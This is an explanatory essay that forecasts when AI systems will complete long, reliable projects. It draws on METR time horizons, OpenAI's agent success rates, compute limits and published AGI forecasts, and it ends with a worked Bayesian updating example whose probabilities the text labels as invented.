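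METR's researchers design useful tests as part of their ordinary work, and they do it entirely on a computer, so this work falls within the second end point. The result is therefore direct evidence against the idea that the trend for coding describes computer-based projects in general. METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a kind of work has a horizon a thousandth as long as coding's but improves at the same rate, it will reach coding's current horizon after about ten doublings. That would take a little over three years if the horizon doubles every four months, or a little over five years if it doubles every 196 days.

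### Slower growth in real work

Until autumn 2026, hardly anyone outside the AI companies could tell how horizons on METR's tasks compared with horizons on real work. OpenAI has since published results from its own research staff. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

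These four numbers are enough for a rough version of METR's calculation. Taking the middle of each range (2.8 and 5.7 hours) and fitting METR's type of curve gives:

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon on real work is several times shorter than on METR's tasks, but it is growing almost as fast. The 80% horizon has hardly changed. The agents got much better at longer tasks, which they used to fail most of the time, but they did not become reliable at short ones.

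The 80% figures are uncertain because both lie far below the range the data cover, but Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data. After allowing for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, he estimates that agents succeed at 80% of tasks that take about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than a line through METR's results would predict. Some forecasters convert general test scores into METR horizons, which gives values 33 times too long for OpenAI's tasks and 41 times too long for Google's.

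Naam acknowledges that exponential growth would soon close even a 33-fold gap, so his finding about the growth rate matters more. A gap of that size is about five doublings, which adds 20 months to a forecast if the horizon doubles every four months. If the 80% horizon doubles only every 19 months, it would take 13 years to grow from 16 minutes to the length of a two-week project, and 20 years to reach that of a year-long project.

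The true growth may be faster. Researchers presumably give their agents harder work as the agents improve, which holds the success rate down. A change in the mix of tasks could also hide progress, because OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve its models. It would take at least another year of monthly figures, broken down by type of task, to show whether the 80% horizon is really stuck.

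### The cost of an attempt

A time horizon ignores cost, which all three end points limit. METR has measured cost separately with an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI system and a person achieve the same improvement for the same money. The AI system is cheaper than the person below that budget and more expensive above it. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human contributors needed about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, which costs around $2,500 at $150 an hour.

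Six models each had up to $10,000 to spend on the same problem. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 sped up the training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. The models' expenditure horizons, the points where people become cheaper, ranged from zero to $3,300. The highest would pay for 22 hours of a researcher's time, which is not far from the 16 hours on METR's main chart. The closeness may be a coincidence, because the human costs are very uncertain and the result comes from a single contest that people had already optimised heavily.

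Judging by OpenAI's figures, cost could become a constraint. In October, its median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at the prices outside customers pay, 62% more than in September. At METR's rate of $150 an hour, a researcher's eight-hour day costs $1,200. OpenAI evidently thinks the extra output is worth it, and it doesn't pay its own list prices. But a system that costs twice a person's pay just to help that person would be far over the second end point's cost limit.

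### Limits on computing power

These extrapolations assume that whatever has driven the growth will continue, and much of the growth has come from increases in computing power. The faster pace since 2024 is probably partly due to developers moving more of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which had been a small part of training. A developer can raise that share from 1% to 50% only once, and after that the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the total.

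The total computing power that developers use can't keep growing at the recent pace for long, because money, chips and electricity are limited. If a training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and the cost triples every year, it reaches $81 billion in 2030 and $729 billion in 2032. Cheaper chips and better algorithms would help, but developers need computing power to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms.

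A slowdown would matter most if it came early. Suppose the 80% horizon doubles every four months until spring 2028, reaching about 200 hours, and only once a year after that. It would reach 2,000 hours in mid-2031, about two years later than with steady growth. If it instead doubled only every three years after spring 2028, it would reach 2,000 hours in 2038. In either case, a system could complete two-week projects before the slowdown began.

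AI systems may also speed up AI research enough to offset slower growth in computing power. METR sent four researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks and published their findings on 5 November 2026. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's scores on a broad index of tests had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this, and attributed most of it to the use of AI in research. It saw no sign of significant bottlenecks ahead. If a four-month doubling time shortened in proportion, to about two months, the 80% horizon would grow from 3.1 hours to a working year in 20 months.

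Outsiders can't check much of this. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, which it considered proprietary. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think that higher spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding also concerns only why progress sped up. The rest of the progress may still have required computing power, in which case AI systems doing research would run short of it, as human researchers do. Cotra told Mother Jones that the debate most needs much more and better evidence, although she also said that some of the evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year.

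### What would turn years into decades

The 80% horizon would take twenty years to grow from 3.1 hours to 2,000 only if it doubled every 26 months on average, four times slower than the slowest of METR's three rates. Most of the faults in the method are too small to cause such a delay. Inflated human times, a stricter success rate and a thousandfold lag in some kinds of work each add between a few months and about five years, and even together they are unlikely to add twenty.

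A lasting failure to become reliable could keep systems from meeting the end point. If the length of real work tasks they complete 50% of the time keeps rising but the length they complete 80% of the time barely does, as OpenAI's figures weakly suggest, systems will attempt ever longer projects without finishing enough of them. An end to growth in computing power within the next year or two could have the same effect, but only if neither better algorithms nor AI researchers made up for it.

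The trend would also be a poor guide if judgement on long projects does not develop from skill at short, checkable tasks. Developers have trained their systems most heavily on tasks that software can score, and METR's tasks are of this kind, so horizons could keep doubling while systems still failed to produce one useful test for METR's staff. The 9.3 doublings would then help predict when systems could complete year-long programming projects with clear specifications, but would be little help in predicting when a system could decide what a company's new accounting software should do.

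## Combining the evidence into a range of dates and revising it

Published dates for very capable AI run from 2027 to 2050 and later. Forecasters disagree about the evidence, but they are also predicting different events, and some attach conditions that news reports leave out. Sorting the forecasts by end point shows which ones can be compared. None of them directly addresses the third end point, planning open-ended projects such as an office move, which therefore needs a separate estimate.

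### What each forecast predicts

The AI Futures Project's "automated coder" comes close to the second end point, but only for software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) defines it as an AI for which the leading company "would rather fire its human software engineers than forego AI usage for coding". A very fast system that finished only 60% of its projects might meet this definition, but it would not meet the second end point, which requires 80%.

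To date the automated coder, the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so the method assumes that the excess over 1 grows exponentially:

time needed = log₂((uplift required − 1) / (uplift now − 1)) × doubling time

Kokotajlo put the present uplift at 2, the required uplift at 20 and the doubling time for the excess over 1 at five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. But the present uplift is uncertain. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Anthropic employees surveyed in April gave an average of 4. With the same doubling time, starting from 1.2 gives May 2029 and starting from 4 gives autumn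 2027.

The group also extrapolated METR's time horizons and the revenue of AI companies, and the three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have favoured their existing views without noticing.

Three months later, METR's report on Anthropic led Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) to revise their forecasts. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, they all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" during 2027. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without any AI. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expects the fastest progress of the group, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

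METR had guessed that AI caused about 80% of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. From this, Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI is already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of *AI 2027*, the group's 2025 scenario. Their forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown, and they warn that they published hurriedly and may have made modelling errors. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks their direction is right but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

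OpenAI's date of March 2028 is a company goal with no stated probability. By then, it wants an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision and, according to Fortune (2026), can set its own research questions. OpenAI says it has already reached the previous stage, an "automated research intern" that carries out "well-defined research tasks under human direction". However, a person had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote. Choosing what to investigate is much closer to general planning than carrying out an assigned task is, so OpenAI's goal depends on an ability for which it has published little evidence.

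On the forecasting website Metaculus, more than 1,800 people have answered each of two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI). For a "weakly general" system, the median forecast in late October 2026 was 3 September 2027, with half of the probability between September 2026 and November 2029. For the first "general AI system", the median was 8 November 2030, with half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036.

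The weaker question requires very little planning, because a system could meet all four of its criteria without organising anything that lasts a week. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised* requires a single system to pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges cannot tell it from a person), resolve ambiguous sentences, do well on a school mathematics exam, and explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge after less than 100 hours of play.

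The stronger question also consists of tests, but harder ones. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a prediction market that copies the question, describes a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and try to expose the system as a machine. The question also requires a robot that can assemble a complicated model car from instructions. The robot requirement is stricter than the third end point, since an office planner can hire a person to do physical work, but the question is much easier in other respects.

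The most demanding definition comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The institute asked its panel of AI specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, about a commercial system that outperforms 90% of professionals in "every primarily non-physical occupation", on at least 90% of the useful tasks in each, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065, and the superforecasters' median date is 2047.

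| Forecast | What has to happen | Nearest end point | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI researchers alone beat the best people without AI | Second, in AI research only | 2027, with no deliberate slowdown |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An AI sets and pursues its own research questions under supervision | Second, in AI research only | March 2028 (goal) |
| Metaculus, weaker question | One system passes four tests | None | September 2027 |
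| Metaculus, stronger question | One system passes harder tests, including robotics | None | November 2030 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | AI beats 90% of professionals in every desk occupation | Second and much of the third | 2050, if before 2100 |

### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Asking the same people two different questions isolates the effect of the definition. On Metaculus, the stronger tests add three years and two months to the forecast. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers by Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors, wording mattered nearly as much as in the 2016 survey. The median date was 2047 when the question was about tasks and 2116 when it was about occupations. Changing the definition can therefore move the date by more than the difference between an enthusiast's forecast and a sceptic's.

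When different people answer the same question, the gap between their answers comes from disagreement about AI itself. The institute's experts and superforecasters are three years apart on AGI. In April, Kokotajlo and his colleague Lifland were two years apart on the automated coder, at mid-2028 and mid-2030. The forecasters' uncertainty about their own answers is larger than either gap. Even assuming AGI arrives this century, the median expert puts half the probability in the 26 years between 2039 and 2065.

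Removing the assumption that AGI will arrive moves the date later. If AGI has an 80% chance of ever arriving, and a 50% chance of arriving by 2050 if it does, its overall chance of arriving by 2050 is 40%. For the overall chance to reach 50%, the conditional chance has to reach 62.5%. Interpolating between the panel's figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that at about 2057. Combining two medians like this is rough, but "experts expect AGI by 2050" overstates what the panel predicted.

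Manifold's copy of the stronger Metaculus question has shown an expected year of 2036, while Metaculus gives 2030 for the same criteria. Much of that gap may arise because an expected year is an average, and a few forecasts of 2080 move an average much later than they would move a median.

Even with better definitions, the AI Futures Project and the institute's experts would still disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down. The institute also asked when an AI would have an 80% success rate on METR-style software tasks that take people eight hours. The median expert said 2030, the median superforecaster 2028, and the median member of the public 2037. By METR's figures, the 80% horizon was 3.1 hours in March 2026 and would reach eight hours by the end of that year even at the slowest of METR's three growth rates. The experts therefore expected the trend to slow sharply, whereas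 the AI Futures Project expects it to speed up.

### Reasons for expecting a decade or more

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led the development of Tesla's self-driving software, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He thought the problems could be solved, but there were many of them. Agents could not operate a computer well, and they did not remember what people told them. He also said that at Tesla, each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% and then to 99.9%, had taken about as much work as the one before.

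The end points require only 80% of projects to succeed, which is less than one nine. But if nobody can correct mistakes, a project with a hundred necessary steps needs between two and three nines at each step, so Karpathy's objection still applies to the steps within a project. Some of his list is out of date a year later. GPT-5.6 Sol can operate a computer well enough to win a long card game, and retained notes greatly raised Astra's scores. Models still don't learn a job over several months as an employee does, and OpenAI's reliability figures are not reassuring.

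Gary Marcus expects a long wait because he thinks language models generalise poorly to situations unlike their training data and need explicit models of the world. Language models that write their own simulators are a good reply to him for games, but not for planning that involves people such as landlords and directors.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor point out that factories took decades to benefit from electricity because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They expect AI to spread at a similar pace, and to improve slowly in fields where mistakes have serious consequences, since developers can't experiment freely there.

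The three end points are defined by what a system can do at a given price, not by how many firms use it. Slow adoption would therefore delay only the third, and only indirectly, because a developer can't collect the results of thousands of office moves if firms won't let its system run them. OpenAI shows how quickly an organisation can adopt agents when it wants to. Until June 2026 its agents worked fewer total hours than its researchers, and by mid-August they worked 3.1 days for every day of human labour. But unlike a removal firm, OpenAI builds the agents, does its research on computers, and can discard a failed experiment.

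### How the institute's panel has done so far

The panel has repeatedly underestimated results on tests. In late 2025 its median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. However, there were only 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five and earlier models had together solved three.

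In April 2026, when the longest 80% horizon was 1.5 hours, the experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that 74% of panellists had moved their rating of AI's eventual importance by no more than one point on a ten-point scale since the previous summer.

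The largest surprise may have been in mathematics. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. There are seven of these famous problems, each with a $1 million prize. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a solution to one of them, with a version that a computer can check. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that 10,000 agents worked on it and that the result is controversial. Anyone who spread the 60% evenly over fifteen years would have expected only a 4% chance in any one year, though an early result does not prove that the forecast was wrong.

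A different group did worse in the institute's 2022 tournament. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave it 8.6%. AI did win gold by then. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* adds that individual forecasters did no better than a simple extrapolation of current trends, partly because many of the tournament's questions concerned things that change slowly. The median of all the forecasts did much better than individual forecasts.

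Forecasters don't always underestimate AI, though. In a separate exercise for 2025, their forecasts for most tests were fairly close. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies one clear exception, a cybersecurity test on which the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low.

This record is a good reason to move the panel's dates for computer-based work earlier. It is a weaker reason to move the 2050 date for AGI, because every missed forecast above involved problems with checkable answers, while the AGI question covers every desk occupation, including those where success is hard to judge. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' short-term accuracy also showed no link to their views on long-term risks, so those who were right about 2025 can't simply be trusted about 2045.

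### An estimate for the third end point

All the probabilities in this estimate are invented. They show how a forecaster can combine conflicting evidence, and readers can replace them with their own. The method starts with three hypotheses about the work that remains:

- Steady engineering: known methods are enough, and progress keeps its present pace. In each year that the third end point has not yet arrived, it has a 25% chance of arriving.
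- Slowing engineering: known methods are enough, but money, electricity or real-world feedback becomes scarce. The chance is 7% a year.
- Missing idea: somebody has to find a method that nobody has yet, for instance for predicting people or for learning on the job. The chance is 3% a year.

A 25% chance each year means an average wait of four years, compared with about 14 years at 7% and 33 years at 3%. If the yearly chance is q, then

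chance within ten years = 1 − (1 − q)¹⁰

which is 94% for steady engineering, 52% for slowing engineering and 26% for a missing idea. Suppose a forecaster gives the three hypotheses weights of 40%, 35% and 25%. The overall chance is

0.40 × 94% + 0.35 × 52% + 0.25 × 26% = 62%

Someone more persuaded by LeCun and Graepel might choose weights of 20%, 30% and 50%, which give a ten-year figure of 47%. One of the two forecasters thinks a missing idea is twice as likely as the other does, but their ten-year figures differ by only 15 points.

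The same numbers also give a range of dates, counted from late 2026:

| Weights (steady, slowing, missing idea) | 25% chance by | 50% chance by | 75% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 35, 25 | 2 years (around the end of 2028) | 6 years (around the end of 2032) | 17 years (early 2044) |
| 20, 30, 50 | 4 years (mid-2030) | 11 years (late 2037) | 28 years (early 2055) |

Both ranges include "years" and "decades". Switching from the first set of weights to the second delays the 25% date by less than two years but the 75% date by eleven years, because waits at 3% a year are so long. A forecaster who reports only the median hides this difference.

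With the first set of weights, the model gives a 13% chance of success by late 2027, which is far too high for a system that must manage months-long projects and succeed at 80% of them. Just observing enough projects would take most of a year. If success is impossible in the first two years and the same yearly chances apply from then on, the chance of success within ten years drops from 62% to 57%.

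The yearly chances may also change. If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, automated researchers could help find the missing idea. Tripling the yearly chance of finding it to 9% would raise the estimate from 62% to 71%. Forecasts about AI research therefore affect the estimate for the office move, even though they don't measure that task.

Forecasters often adjust a model's answer to allow for mistakes they can't identify. Lifland's earlier model put a milestone similar to the automated coder in December 2028, but he chose 2030 and now thinks this was closer to the truth. Halstead's more recent model gave a 70% chance of the automated coder by January 2030, and he lowered it to 60%. A similar allowance is sensible here, since three hypotheses can't cover everything that might happen, such as a war or a ban that stops the work.

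### Revising the estimate

New evidence should change the weights according to how strongly each hypothesis predicted it. This is Bayes' rule:

new weight = old weight × chance of the observation / total of these products

Suppose that within two years a system completes a months-long project in a field without automatic scoring, and that outsiders confirm it. A forecaster might judge that this had an 80% chance of happening if engineering continues steadily, 40% if it slows and 10% if an idea is missing:

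| Hypothesis | Old weight | Chance of the observation | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady engineering | 40% | 0.8 | 0.320 | 66% |
| Slowing engineering | 35% | 0.4 | 0.140 | 29% |
| Missing idea | 25% | 0.1 | 0.025 | 5% |

The products add up to 0.485. With the new weights, the chance of reaching the third end point within ten years rises from 62% to about 79%. One project raises the chance this much because it was eight times more likely under steady engineering than under a missing idea. An observation that is equally likely under all three hypotheses, such as another record in a programming test, would not change the weights.

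If two years pass and no such project appears, that is evidence too. The chances of seeing nothing are 20%, 60% and 90%, and the same calculation lowers the probability from 62% to 47%. The forecaster expects to see the project with a probability of 48.5%, and averaging 79% and 47%, weighted by the chances of seeing and not seeing it, gives 62% again. A forecaster who is sure that next year's news will shorten the estimate should therefore shorten it now. thezvi criticizes many reactions to METR's report for this reason, arguing that people should have changed their forecasts months earlier, when the companies described the same acceleration.

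Counting the same evidence twice is another common mistake. The AI Futures Project moved its dates because of METR's report, so someone who has already allowed for the report should not treat the new dates as separate evidence. In the example, applying the same observation twice would raise the estimate to 86%. The report surprised some well-informed people. thezvi recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems) that Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up research by only 15% to 30% this year. But Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 had already given an estimate of at least 50% six weeks before the report, so a forecaster who had read it had less to learn from the report.

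### Six observations worth waiting for

The chances in this table are also invented, and each row starts again from 62%. The last column gives the chance of reaching the third end point in the ten years after the observation.

| Observation | If steady | If slowing | If an idea is missing | New ten-year chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A months-long project finished without automatic scoring | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 79% |
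| Better work after thirty projects than after one | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 77% |
| Predicting other people's responses as well as managers do | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 73% |
| Winning a new strategy game without reloading | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 71% |
| Slower progress once computing budgets stop growing | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 48% |
| Two years of flat 80% horizons on real work | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 45% |

Completing a months-long project without automatic scoring, such as a real office move, would show that a system can keep making reasonable decisions without being told whether they are right. The main danger is that a company seeking publicity might announce only the one success out of twenty attempts, or leave out the employee who telephoned the landlord whenever the system got stuck. The result would be much more convincing if the company named twenty firms before the work began and let somebody else count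 the human interventions.

Improvement over thirty projects would be evidence of learning on the job. To test for this, an employer could give the same new project to a system that had worked there for a year and to a fresh copy with access to the same files. If the experienced system did better, it would have learned something that the files did not contain. The test works only if the underlying model stays the same, because developers replace their models every few months and a better model halfway through the year would look exactly like learning.

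If a system matched experienced managers at predicting the replies to a few hundred letters, there would be much less reason to think an idea is missing. But most business letters get predictable replies, so a high overall score might come from the easy ones. It would be more useful to compare the system with the managers on replies that surprised at least some of them.

Winning a newly released strategy game without reloading a saved game would show that a system can learn unfamiliar rules without making fatal mistakes, and somebody could run this test next month. It would provide little evidence of how well the system can deal with people. A sequel or close imitation of an older game would mostly test memory. Slow reactions or poor vision could also cause failure, so the game should be turn-based and provide its information as text.

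A year or two of flat spending on computing would distinguish between the two engineering hypotheses. If horizons kept doubling at the same rate, the main cause would be better algorithms or AI researchers. If the pace dropped, computing power was probably the main cause of earlier progress. Deliberate pauses could confuse the result. When OpenAI restricted its Astra-class models in August 2026, the computing power assigned to them in its reinforcement learning work fell by 59% in a week, but about 85% of the lost computing power went to other models. Total spending barely changed while work on the strongest models slowed, so an outsider could easily have mistaken the effect of a safety decision for a technical limit.

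Flat 80% horizons would be the clearest evidence against a fast forecast, especially if 50% horizons kept rising. Two years without reaching the end point also count against it, lowering the 45% in the table to 42%. Naam thinks OpenAI's data already point to flat 80% horizons, but the agents may have been getting harder requests. A company could check this by saving a few hundred real requests from 2026, along with the files as they were when each request was made, and giving them to each new model. If the length at which models fail one request in five still didn't increase, harder requests could not be the explanation.
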